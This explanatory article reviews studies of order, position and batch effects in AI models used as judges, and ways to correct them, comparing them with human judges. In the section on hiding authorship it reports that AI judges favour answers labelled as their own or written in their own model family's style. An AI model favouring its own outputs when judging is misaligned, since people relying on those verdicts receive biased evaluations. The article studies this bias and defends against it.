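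Even a single model can favour different positions on different tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini compare 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each, and the answer shown first won the majority on 21 of them. The sample is small, but chance would rarely favour the first answer that often. *BayesJudge* (2026) used the same model to compare summaries, and it favoured the second. It picked whichever summary was shown second in both orders on 273 pairs, and whichever was shown first in both orders on only 27.

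*BayesJudge* found an even stronger lean in Claude Haiku 4.5. Order affected its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose the summary shown second both times on 794 of them, and the one shown first both times on one. On MT-Bench, the same model had reversed its verdict on only 12.3% of pairs. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on 142 pairs of summaries, with a mild lean towards the one shown second.

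Nobody has a good general explanation for which position models favour. Satisficing may explain why some voters favour the top name, but it doesn't explain the bias in language models, because they process the whole prompt before giving a verdict. Models may also neglect the middle of longer lists. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) describes this problem in prompts containing several long documents. It would resemble California's local elections, where candidates in the middle of the ballot lost the most from the first candidate's advantage.

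Du and Liu also separate a preference for a position from a preference for a label. If the first answer is always labelled A, a model that tends to produce the letter A will appear to favour the first position. Printing B above A on half of the prompts would separate these causes. Swapping the answers can't, because whichever answer comes first is still labelled A.

Testing an AI judge with two identical answers can miss the effect of order, because a judge that can call a tie may do so when the answers are identical and still be influenced by order when they differ. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave AI judges identical plain answers in both orders, and every verdict was a tie. Order did affect the same judges when one answer displayed citations and the other did not. Identical samples isolated the effect of position in the wine tasting, but those tasters had to name a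 favourite.

### Is the effect larger than on a ballot?

Some AI judges favour a position much more strongly than voters do. Being first on an American ballot usually adds one to three percentage points to a candidate's vote, while in the study by Awuni and colleagues, moving an answer from second place to first added about 56 points to its share of wins. That is closer to the result from Ontario, where 22 of 32 people who tasted two glasses of the same wine preferred the first, although the answers in the AI study were not identical.

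For the most consistent judges, the effect can be as small as it is for voters. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed its verdict on 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places, so position can't have changed an answer's share of wins there by more than 3.5 points.

The effect was also fairly small when GPT-5.2 ranked longer lists. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used it to rank five answers to each of 3,000 questions. It ranked each set five times, with the answers shown in a new random order each time, for a total of 15,000 rankings. If order had no effect, each position in the list would have held the top-ranked answer about 20% of the time. The actual shares ranged from 17.9% for the worst position to 22.4% for the best, a spread of 4.5 points. Chance alone would typically produce a spread of about one point, so the effect is real.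 These are net figures, so they don't measure how many rankings would have had a different winner in another order.

A position effect need not change which option wins overall. *AgentLens* (2026) swapped the order in two comparisons of AI coding agents, one between closely matched agents and the other between a strong agent and a weaker one. In both comparisons, the same agent still came out ahead on all five measures after the swap. These measures were totals over many reviews, so the same agent could stay ahead even if some individual verdicts changed. But when an AI judge compares two job applicants only once, a position effect could change who wins.

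## Does an AI judge's verdict on one item affect the next?

An AI judge's verdict on one item often affects the next when the items share a prompt or a conversation. When Xie and Alanwar moved the same items into new random batches of 25, small language models changed 11% to 22% of their verdicts on two tasks, and somewhat larger ones changed 6% to 15%. Giving each item its own prompt prevents this but costs somewhat more. It is less clear whether earlier verdicts make later ones more different, as when a strong interview candidate makes the next one look weaker, or more similar.

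Language models write their answers piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. A model grading a batch of 25 exam answers reads all 25 and then writes its verdicts in order. When it writes the twelfth verdict, the other 24 answers and the 11 earlier verdicts can all affect it. An instruction to ignore them, such as "Each answer is graded on its own" in Xie and Alanwar's grading prompt, is not enough to prevent this.

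A model grading a batch has read every item before it writes its first verdict, while an interviewer judging the first candidate of the day has not yet met the others. A model that receives items one at a time in a long conversation is more like the interviewer.

### The same items in different batches

Xie and Alanwar had models rate how harmful social-media comments are, mark short science answers against a reference answer, and guess a review's star rating. Each of the three tasks had 2,000 items. The models graded every item alone and in batches of 25, with three different random groupings. Five of the models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and four had 14 to 32 billion.

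In one case, a student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition is in its range of tolerance. A small Qwen model marked the answer correct when grading it alone. It marked the same answer partly correct in two batches and correct in a third, with high confidence each time.

Some verdicts change after any edit to a prompt, so Xie and Alanwar also tested rewording the instructions and renaming the items' labels. Putting items in a new batch changed a larger share of verdicts on harm and science answers than the more disruptive of these two edits did, by 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points for the smaller models and 4.2 to 9.1 points for the larger ones. Star ratings were easier, and a new batch moved only 2.9% to 3.9% of reviews across the line between three and four stars.

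All nine models are open-weight and small by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not hold for the strongest judges. In an earlier test with a closed model that moderates Chinese video comments, grading 16 comments at a time instead of one changed 9.2% of verdicts on one set of comments and 10.7% on another. Rerunning the same batches changed fewer than 2% of verdicts.

Batching hardly changed overall accuracy. Xie and Alanwar measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen item that people had labelled harmful, or correct, above one they had not, and batching changed this rate by between −3.3 and +1.0 percentage points for the smaller models. An accuracy check can miss the problem because errors move from one item to another. Suppose a judge grades 100 students' answers twice, in different batches, and gets 25 wrong each time, with 18 of the errors the same. Its accuracy is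 75% both times, but seven students gain the right grade and seven others lose it. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) describes the same problem in models that score search results, where two models can rank equally well but lead to different decisions.

### Slot, order and neighbours

Moving an item to a new batch changes its place in the prompt (its slot), the order of its neighbours, and which items those neighbours are (membership, in Xie and Alanwar's term). To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar changed some of the three and held the rest fixed. The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed when the five smaller models judged harm and science answers.

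| What changed | Verdicts changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the wording of the instructions | 5.7 |
| Order of the neighbours | 10.8 |
| Order of the neighbours and the item's slot | 13.6 |
| Order and membership, same slot | 13.1 |
| Order, membership and slot | 14.8 |

Shuffling a batch changed 13.6% of verdicts even though every item kept the same 24 neighbours. Replacing the neighbours as well raised this only to 14.8%. The order of the neighbours accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation in the underlying scores between batches, and the item's own position accounted for 9% to 32%. In a later, more precise experiment, which neighbours an item had accounted for 11% to 22%.

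Verdicts in the first slot were the most stable. When only the order of the neighbouring texts changed, 4.0% of them changed, compared with about 10% to 12% in the other slots tested. A model writing its first verdict has read all the texts but has no earlier verdicts to follow or react against. This stability doesn't make the first verdict more accurate.

Even a small shift in score can change many verdicts, because a pass mark turns scores into a yes or no and some items lie close to it. Xie and Alanwar describe this with a model in which scores follow a bell curve. If the pass mark is in the middle of the curve, the share of items that get different verdicts in two batches is:

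share that differ = arccos(1 − D) / π

D is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the batch rather than the item. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points overall, and the batch contributes a standard deviation of 1 point. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so D is 1%, and 4.5% of items get a different verdict. If the batch contributes about 3.2 points, D is 10% and 14.4% of items get a different verdict. When D is small, the percentage of verdicts that change grows with the square root of D, so cutting D to a tenth leaves about a third of the changes. Xie and Alanwar estimated D at 6% to 24% for the smaller models on the two harder tasks.

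### Earlier verdicts or neighbouring texts?

An AI judge's decision on an item is affected by both its earlier verdicts and the texts of the neighbouring items in the batch. Xie and Alanwar took 200 items per task, put each one in the middle or at the end of a batch, and stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on that item. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, which is less than the sum of the separate effects, so the two influences overlap.

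After only one of these swaps, the verdicts no longer fit the texts, and the mismatch may itself disturb the model. A gentler edit, which replaced the earlier verdicts with those the model had given the same neighbours when it graded them alone, changed only 2% to 12% of decisions. Lowering the earlier verdicts by one level changed 8% to 54%, which suggests that models respond to the verdicts' content and not just their presence.

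### Judging in a running conversation

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", studied what happens when items arrive one at a time. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether some code was ready for use or whether a forum comment was appropriate. They saw each item both in a fresh conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers. Those earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no", or evenly mixed.

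In 15.3% of the comparisons, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave in a fresh conversation. The shift was more than twice as strong on items where its answers had varied in a fresh conversation. Fifty earlier answers had no more effect on average than five.

In another experiment, three small models judged 21 items in a single conversation, so their earlier answers were part of the context for later ones. When the order was fixed, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the last third. When good and bad items alternated, the share showed no detectable drift.

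The order of the items could explain this pattern even if verdicts did not build on one another. The fixed order ran from seven clearly good items through seven borderline ones to seven clearly bad ones. As Temkit warns, a judge unaffected by its earlier answers would also say "no" more often towards the end. Interleaving removes the trend in quality, so we would expect a flat result whether or not the history affects the verdicts. With only 21 places in the sequence, a moderate drift could also go unnoticed. The interleaved verdicts still differed from those in fresh conversations by about 12 percentage points on average, so interleaving did not make the judgements independent.

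Temkit also tested where in a conversation earlier verdicts matter most. Two models saw 50 earlier answers, of which 45 were evenly mixed and the other five leaned towards "no". Putting those five at the start, at the end or spread throughout made no detectable difference. But an evenly mixed history alone had shifted these models' verdicts about as much as these histories did, so the experiment can't show whether the most recent verdict matters more than older ones, as it does for human interviewers.

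### Pulled closer or pushed away?

For items judged in the same batch, the best evidence is for a contrast effect. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked two OpenAI models and two Llama 2 models to rate how relevant documents were to a search. The same fairly relevant documents followed either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. With four earlier and four later documents, all four models rated the later ones lower when the earlier ones were highly relevant. The larger Llama model stopped doing this in longer batches, and it showed a weak effect in the opposite direction with eight earlier and eight later documents.

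Human assessors of search results show the same contrast, as did the interviewers in Radbruch and Schiprowski's study. More recent models can behave similarly. Li and Ding (2026) report in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* that three commercial models were less likely to accept a research proposal right after accepting another.

In other set-ups, seeing an earlier score has shifted models' marks. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note giving an earlier score. That score was random but always below 4, the mark needed for acceptance. Seven models marked the texts lower when the note was included. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average mark fell by 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

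Because the earlier score belonged to the same text, this effect is more like skating judges letting first-round results affect their second-round marks than like contrast between neighbours. The AI judges may have been reacting to learning that the text had already failed, rather than being pulled towards a particular number. In a closer look at a few models, the presence of the note mattered much more than whether the earlier score was high or low within its range.

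Temkit also reports a pull towards earlier verdicts, but most of the study's figures suggest the opposite. Its bias score is the change in how often a model gives the answer that was most common in the history, so a pull should make the score positive. After mostly "yes" answers, the score was +5 percentage points, which fits. After mostly "no" answers, it was −11 points, which by this definition means that the models said "no" less often. Temkit interprets the minus sign as a move towards "no", but when the study checked two models' probabilities on code review, both kinds of history made "yes" more likely.

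If the definition is right, a history of judgements made models more lenient on average, whatever those judgements were. They were about 6 points more lenient after mostly refusals than after mostly approvals, which would be a contrast effect.

A tendency to avoid streaks could produce the same pattern. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Gemma switched between heads and tails too often when inventing a series of coin flips, as people tend to do. A model with that habit might avoid giving the same verdict twice in a row, although inventing random flips is a very different task from judging a text.

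Xie and Alanwar's editing method could help settle whether an AI judge's verdicts move toward or away from its earlier ones. They counted how many verdicts changed, but not whether the changes went up or down. A further test could raise or lower the earlier verdicts, keep the texts the same, and record the direction of each change. Repeating it with stronger and weaker neighbouring texts would show whether the model contrasts the items themselves.

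### Human causes that models lack

Tiredness, hunger and a dulled sense of taste have no evident counterpart in AI judges, since a model's parameters stay the same from the first verdict to the last. Models can handle a long prompt worse than a short one, but that depends on the amount of text, not on how long they have been working. Late entrants also can't improve their work by knowing what they have to beat, because the texts are finished before judging starts.

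A human judge's memory of the first pianist also fades, while the first item in a prompt stays there word for word, even if the model makes little use of it. Unkelbach and Memmert found that human examiners give cautious marks early on. There is less reason to expect this when a model marks a batch, because it has seen all the items before it marks any, but it could still happen in a conversation where items arrive one at a time.

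Some other causes of sequence effects in human judges may also affect AI judges. A model can compare an item with its neighbours, and it could balance its verdict against the earlier ones, since they are all in the text it reads.

Asking an AI judge to simulate a less suggestible person is an unreliable fix. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told three older models to adopt various personalities. An open-minded personality reduced contrast in all eight set-ups for one Llama model but in only two of eight for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not check whether the verdicts stayed accurate.

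### One item per prompt

Long breaks seemed to weaken contrast in the German interviews. Starting a new prompt that contains nothing from the previous one gives an AI judge a complete break between any two items. Both Temkit and Xie and Alanwar recommend this when individual verdicts matter.

Voting is a weaker remedy. Xie and Alanwar divided the items into batches in two different ways and had the smaller models grade every batch in nine different orders. Taking the majority verdict for each item required nine times as much grading and still left 52% to 60% of the differences between the two divisions. Reordering a batch can't remove the influence of which items are in it. A majority vote also discards how close each score was to the pass mark. Even if batch membership had no effect, voting across nine orders would have left 42% to 45% of the differences.

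Voting over different batches averages out the effect of which items are judged together, but it doesn't reproduce the verdicts that models give to items on their own. Verdicts from a single batch differed from those individual verdicts on 10.9% to 19.8% of items, and the majority verdict from fifteen batches still differed on 8.4% to 17.8%. Batching can shift verdicts in a consistent direction as well as make them more variable. The smaller Gemma model, for example, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them alone and 31% when it judged them in batches.

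Grading an item alone sometimes gives a worse verdict than taking the majority across fifteen batches. When the two verdicts differed, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Fairness is the stronger reason to grade each item in a separate prompt, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on whose answers were in the same batch.

Xie and Alanwar advise grading ambiguous items separately and think batches may be acceptable for easy tasks such as star ratings. Making this choice for a whole task is safer than making it item by item, because even high-confidence verdicts can change. On the two harder tasks, verdicts changed between batches 6% to 21% of the time for items that a model had graded with high confidence alone, and 14% to 38% of the time for items it had graded with low confidence.

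Separate prompts cost more because the model has to process the same instructions for every item. Many providers reduce this cost by storing the start of a prompt and charging less when it is used again. Ignoring the model's output and the initial cost of storage, the cost per item is:

separate prompts = reuse rate × instructions + item

batch = instructions / number of items + item

Suppose the instructions are 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes), each item is 100 tokens, and reusing stored text costs a tenth of the normal price. Judging each item in a separate prompt then costs the equivalent of 200 full-price tokens per item. Without storage, it would cost 1,100, or 140 if 25 items shared a prompt. Providers store only the start of a prompt, so the instructions must come before the item. The stored text must also meet a minimum length, which ranges from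 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. On an organisation's own computers, reusing the instructions costs almost nothing.

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) argues for batches instead. Eight models classified 3,962 tweets, and accuracy stayed stable for most models with up to 100 tweets per prompt. This doesn't contradict Xie and Alanwar, because individual verdicts can change while accuracy stays the same. A researcher estimating how many tweets take each side of a debate may accept those changes if the totals stay the same, but batching shifted the totals for Gemma.

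*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) found that putting several political texts in one prompt made locally run models only about 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast. With ten texts per prompt, one Gemma 4 model gave unusable responses for 72% of the items in one task.

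## Which of the human remedies work for panels of models?

Giving each judge a separate random order, which live contests can't do, works for panels of models and costs nothing extra. An AI judge can also read the same answers in both orders without remembering the first reading. Exact rotation and Williams designs add little once a panel uses several random orders. Hiding who wrote the answers can reduce favouritism but not the effect of order. None of these methods helps if the organiser can redraw the order until their preferred answer wins.

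### Three judges who always pick the first answer

Suppose three AI judges compare answers A and B, and each always picks whichever it reads first. If all three read the answers in the same order, the first answer wins 3–0. The vote is unanimous, but the order alone determines the result.

If each judge gets a separate random order, each vote is a coin toss, and so is the majority decision. Neither answer has an advantage, but the panel still picks a winner for no good reason, and a panel of three will be unanimous a quarter of the time.

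If every judge reads the pair in both orders, each picks A once and B once. The result is a 3–3 tie, which is correct because these judges' verdicts contain no information about quality. The panel needs six readings instead of three.

Some panels of models show every judge the candidates in the same order. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes one such system for visual puzzles, which had the highest verified score on that test in February 2026. It generates up to 29 candidate solutions per puzzle and shows them all to three judges, who each give 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Land lists the fixed order as a limitation. All three judges are copies of GPT-5.2, so they probably favour the same places in the list. Shuffling the candidates separately for each judge would be an easy improvement, although nobody has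 measured how much harm the fixed order does.

A panel of different models still needs to see the answers in different orders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make their errors independent. Stronger judges were less affected by order, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models tested, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

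### What does a forced tie throw away?

Researchers often count a pair as a tie when a judge's verdicts in the two orders conflict. Awuni and colleagues did this, and their judges reversed on 55.4% of pairs, all of which became ties. They point out that this cancels the effect of position but also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

For example, a judge might pick A 95% of the time when A comes first and 20% of the time when A comes second. Order matters a great deal to this judge, but so does quality, because B wins only 80% of the time when it comes first, compared with 95% for A. With one reading in each order, the two verdicts conflict on 77% of such pairs, while A wins both readings on 19% and B wins both on 4%.

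Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, estimate each judge's order effect and subtract it. Their model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't.

log-odds of picking A when A is first = quality of A − quality of B + order effect

log-odds of picking A when A is second = quality of A − quality of B − order effect

In the example, the two log-odds are 2.94 and −1.39. Half their difference, 2.17, is the order effect, and their average, 0.78, is the difference in quality. Without an order effect, the judge would pick A about 69% of the time. Averaging 95% and 20% directly gives 57.5%, which is still above 50% but understates the preference for A. Under this model, averaging the percentages always pulls an uneven preference towards 50% when there is an order effect.

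One reading in each order isn't enough to estimate the 95% and the 20%, so the method combines many comparisons. It assumes that a judge's order effect is the same size in log-odds for every pair. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 models on three sets of answers that people had also compared.

The method can sometimes estimate the order effect even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose A always comes before B and C, and B always comes before C. The order effect then equals the log-odds of A beating B, plus those of B beating C, minus those of A beating C, because the qualities cancel. The method fails if a company always puts its current model's answers first and compares them only with answers from new models. The current model's wins could then be due to its quality or its position, as with an incumbent who always heads the ballot.

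To test DIAL, Cai and colleagues took the five judges most sensitive to order and kept only 5% of the readings in the swapped order. They then added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, whatever it contained. DIAL's predictions of human preferences stayed stable, while predictions from methods that ignored order got worse.

The assumption of a constant order effect is doubtful, but moderate violations may not matter much. In a simulation where the effect varied from pair to pair, the rank correlation between DIAL's ranking and the true one fell from about 0.97 to 0.93, which was still higher than the 0.89 for a ranking based only on 800 simulated human comparisons. A model can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another, as GPT-4o-mini does, so researchers should estimate the effect separately for each task.

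Estimating the order effect makes sense when someone is ranking many models from thousands of comparisons. When a firm is choosing between two job applicants, a tie is more useful because it shows that the judge's choice depends on the order, and a person can then look at both applications.

Order bias is also easier to correct than most other biases in AI judges, because the same answer can be shown first in one reading and second in the next. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's bias toward long answers from a real difference in quality, since both explanations predict the same verdicts. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. The equivalent test for length, showing the judge the same content in a short and a long version, did separate the two.

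### Does exact rotation beat random order?

With ten readings per item, random orders work about as well as exact rotation. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, using the order of the score options rather than the order of the answers. Their judges read one text and a list describing what deserves each score from 1 to 5, then chose a score. When every score appears equally often in every position, each position should hold the chosen score 20% of the time if position has no effect. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score in the last position 31.4% of the time and the one in the first position 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias.

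The researchers compared three ways of ordering the scores across ten readings. The balanced method used ten orders in which each score appeared in each position twice. The random method used ten randomly chosen orders, and the fixed method repeated the usual order from 1 to 5. The researchers then measured how closely the average scores from six models matched human ratings of stories and summaries.

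The balanced and random methods were statistically indistinguishable in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set. The balanced method clearly beat the fixed one in 8 of the 12, mainly with judges that strongly favoured a particular position, and raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.08. It made little difference for judges that hardly favoured any position.

Using three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten orders gave, and using five gave about 85%. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave only 8%. A judge set to give its most likely answer returns nearly the same score each time, so repeating the same prompt mostly repeats the same error.

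It makes sense that ten random orders are enough. Suppose the first place makes an option 10 percentage points more likely to win. In a fixed order, one option gets the whole 10 points. Over ten random orders of five options, each option comes first twice on average, so its average bonus is 2 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Rotating the options so that each comes first equally often would remove this variation, but other errors in the scores are probably larger.

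Rotation is more useful when there are few readings. If four judges compare two answers in separate random orders, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four read them in the same order. Showing one order to two judges and the reverse to the other two prevents this without adding any readings.

The order of the score options also affected which text scored highest. When the judges scored four competing texts, the balanced and fixed methods gave different top-scoring texts on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these differences may only be ties that the balanced method broke, because repeating a fixed order tends to give whole-number scores, and several texts can share the highest score.

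Organisers may need to shuffle the scoring criteria as well as the options. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria changed the scores. In one case, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

### Do instructions or examples help?

Telling an AI judge to ignore the order of the options hardly helps. In the study by Xu and colleagues, this instruction left the model's preference for certain positions 99% as strong as before, and asking the model to check each score description step by step left it 92% as strong. The German grant programme likewise saw no clear improvement when it explained the contrast effect to its evaluators.

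Including two worked examples in the prompt, one from each end of the scale, worked better and cut the preference for certain positions by about a third. Most of the effect remained, so a panel should also vary the order.

### Is a Williams design worth the trouble?

A Williams design gives a small improvement with some models and none with others. It makes each item follow every other item equally often, so it should be most useful when several items share a prompt. In Li and Ding's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Each batch contained all 30 in a new random order, and the model accepted or rejected them one by one.

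Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. The 6.4-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it, at most about 3.4 points, would appear even if Gemini ignored its earlier verdicts. Every batch has the same 30 proposals, so once a good one has appeared, the rest are slightly worse on average. The Indian loan officers' sessions had the same flaw.

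Li and Ding's statistical model avoids the problem by estimating the quality of each proposal:

log-odds of acceptance = quality + effect of a previous acceptance + effect of being first + leniency of the batch

The second term applies only after an acceptance, and the third only to the first proposal. Leniency accounts for a model accepting more proposals in some batches than in others. For Gemini, the effect of a previous acceptance was −0.53, which would lower a 70% chance of acceptance to about 58%. The other two models also became less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting one, and each of Claude's verdicts depended on its previous three verdicts.

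The researchers tested the model on 100 new batches, using it to predict how often each verdict would appear one, two or three places after another. Of the 36 observed rates, 34 fell within the predicted ranges, about as many as expected from a good model.

They then simulated picking the best of six items by counting acceptances. The table shows how often the best item ranked first when the simulated judge behaved like Claude Haiku 4.5.

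| Number of batches | Random orders (%) | Williams design (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.7 | 47.9 |
| 12 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| 18 | 48.1 | 51.2 |

The Williams design made no detectable difference for the simulated Gemini. With six equally good items, that judge would accept between 66% and 70% in every position, so there is little position effect to balance. The simulated Claude would accept the first item 91% of the time and the second only 42%, because the second nearly always follows an acceptance. An item that happens to come first more often than its rivals therefore gains a lot.

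Even with Claude, the gain would shrink in larger batches, because the unevenness is mostly in the first position and each item appears there less often. Researchers can also get much the same benefit by fitting the statistical model to ordinary shuffled batches. With 18 batches, this method found the best item 50.9% of the time. If the items don't need to be compared with each other, putting each one in its own prompt avoids the problem.

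Whichever design organisers choose, they need to make a new random draw for each batch. Reusing one random order for all 200 batches would give every proposal the same place and the same predecessor each time, so the average would never converge on the right answer.

### Why can more readings make a comparison worse?

Shuffling doesn't solve every problem with average scores. Suppose a researcher compares the acceptance rates of two groups to find out whether group A's proposals are better than group B's. Li and Ding show that this comparison can give the wrong answer if proposal quality varies more in one group than in the other.

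Two groups of proposals with the same average quality can have different acceptance rates. Rates can't go above 100%, so an excellent proposal gains less from its extra quality than a poor one loses. For example, if both proposals in group B have a quality of 1 in log-odds, each has a 73% chance of acceptance. If group A has one proposal with a quality of 3 and one with −1, its average quality is also 1, but their chances of acceptance are 95% and 27%, an average of 61%. Group A therefore looks 12 points worse than group B.

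More readings measure this 12-point gap more precisely but do not shrink it. In a simulation with two groups of equal average quality, the usual test wrongly reported a difference 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150, when the rate should have been about 5%. Li and Ding's model kept the rate close to 5% when they used its standard significance test.

Whether the acceptance rates are misleading depends on the question. A funder who wants to know which group will have more successful proposals should compare acceptance rates, but comparing average quality requires the model. Shuffling can't remove this problem, because it would exist even with a judge unaffected by order.

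Li and Ding also tried both approaches on real data. Two statistical methods had each picked out pairs of related terms from research papers, and the AI judges assessed which pairs were meaningful. An earlier human evaluation had favoured one method. Comparing acceptance rates gave the same result as that evaluation for GPT-5.4-mini, no clear answer for Claude, and clearly favoured the other method for Gemini. The statistical model matched the human evaluation for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, and gave no clear answer for Gemini. This is only one example, and the human evaluation isn't an independent standard, because it came from a paper by Li and others that introduced the favoured method.

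### What can hiding authorship do?

Hiding authorship stops an AI judge from reacting to a name, but the judge may still favour a familiar style.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of names from those of style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated each other's choices. Every model's choices used the list's wording, so the wording couldn't reveal which model had made a selection.

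Without labels showing which model had made each selection, the judges did not favour their own selections once the researchers had adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. With labels, the judges scored selections marked as their own about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those marked as another model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this preference, so removing labels is worthwhile.

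Ordinary answers contain more clues. Taylor, Brikman and Awate (2026), in *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions*, had models translate puns into French, then removed the models' names and shuffled the translations. Two of the four finalists for each pun came from Google's Gemini models. A Gemini 3.1 Pro judge chose one of those two 72.4% of the time, while a GPT-5.5 judge did so about 54% of the time and a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge about 45%. All three judges saw the same translations, so translation quality can't explain the differences. The Gemini judge may have recognised Gemini's style, or it may favour the kind of puns that Gemini models write.

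Awuni and colleagues found a smaller preference in all four of the model families they tested. Their judges marked only other models' answers, but gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Text from the same family was also about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%. If judges favour text because it is predictable to them, hiding the author's name won't remove the preference.

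Disguising the style of answers has had mixed results. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms made judges less likely to favour their own answers, but the preference came back when the researchers removed more of the differences in style.

Some of the reported favouritism may not be favouritism. Chae and colleagues report that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) traced about 90% of it to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. But uncertainty alone doesn't explain why different judges favoured different model families when they compared the same answers.

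Panel designers can deal with the remaining preference by including one judge from each family, or by leaving out a judge's vote when an answer comes from its own family. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, moving from a balanced panel to a different mix of families changed 18.5% of the results.

### Hiding earlier verdicts

Earlier verdicts are much easier to hide from models than from people, because starting a new prompt removes them. The members of an AI panel can also vote without seeing each other's votes.

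This doesn't work inside a batch, where the model's earlier verdicts can affect its later ones. It also doesn't remove an effect that the judges share, such as the three judges always picking the first answer.

Showing a model judge its earlier verdict does little to reduce its preference for certain positions. Xu and colleagues showed their judges the score each had given a text under the usual order, then had them score it again. The preference remained 94% as strong.

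### Who sets the order?

A panel of models is easy to rerun with a new random order, which also makes it easy to cheat. If two answers are so close that the order decides the winner, each draw gives either answer a 50% chance of winning. Someone who can secretly make up to five draws has a 97% chance of getting the result they want, and could then truthfully say that the winning order was random.

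A dishonest organiser could also skip the draw. Xu and colleagues warn that if people use AI models to fill in questionnaires, whoever arranges the options can steer the answers. An employer that knows its AI judge favours the second résumé could put a preferred applicant's résumé second.

Elections have faced this problem longer. California law sets the procedure for drawing the state's random alphabet. In Texas, Grant found signs that someone had manipulated some of the county draws. An AI panel needs a similar rule, under which someone with no stake in the result sets the order, and fixes the number of readings before seeing any verdicts.

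The organiser should also record the draw. Computers usually generate random orders from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who has the seed and the program can reproduce the orders. Chae and colleagues used a separate seed for each run to shuffle both the story ingredients and the scoring criteria. An organiser could still try hundreds of seeds and publish the most convenient one, so the seed should come from a source the organiser doesn't control, such as the numbers in a future public lottery.

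Publishing the order of the answers with each verdict lets outsiders check for an order effect. Without one, a panel that compares 400 pairs once each, with the answers in random order, should pick the first answer about 200 times. A share above 55%, which is about two standard errors above half, would suggest that the panel favours the answer it sees first.

Even with a fair, recorded draw, a single result can depend on luck. Taylor and colleagues shuffled their translations and still found that a translation's position affected the judges' choices. They suggest judging each set in several orders, which requires more judgments but shows which results change with the order.

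### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Human result | Result with models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate random order for each judge | Averages out place effects, but live contests can't use it | Stops three first-place pickers from giving an automatic 3–0 win | Use by default |
| Both orders for each judge | Hard to do, because people remember the first reading | Cancels a pure position effect but turns weak preferences into ties | Use for important single decisions |
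| Estimating the order effect | Needs random draws and many contests | DIAL stayed stable after eight first-place pickers joined | Use for large rankings |
| Exact rotation | Removes almost all of the first-place advantage in California's statewide races | About as good as random orders with ten readings | Use when there are few readings |
| Williams design | Balances which wine each wine follows | Picked the best of six 1 to 3 points more often with one model, no gain with another | Optional |
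| Telling judges about the effect | No clear improvement among German grant evaluators | Left the effect 99% as strong; two worked examples cut it by a third | Don't rely on it |
| Hiding authorship | Can make hiring fairer but doesn't change the order | Removes the effect of labels but not of familiar style | Use against favouritism, not order effects |
| Hiding earlier verdicts | Skating judges used first-round scores despite instructions | A new prompt hides them completely | Use by default |
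| A recorded draw by an outsider | California's law sets a procedure; some Texas draws looked manipulated | Secret redraws are cheap and easy | Make it a rule |
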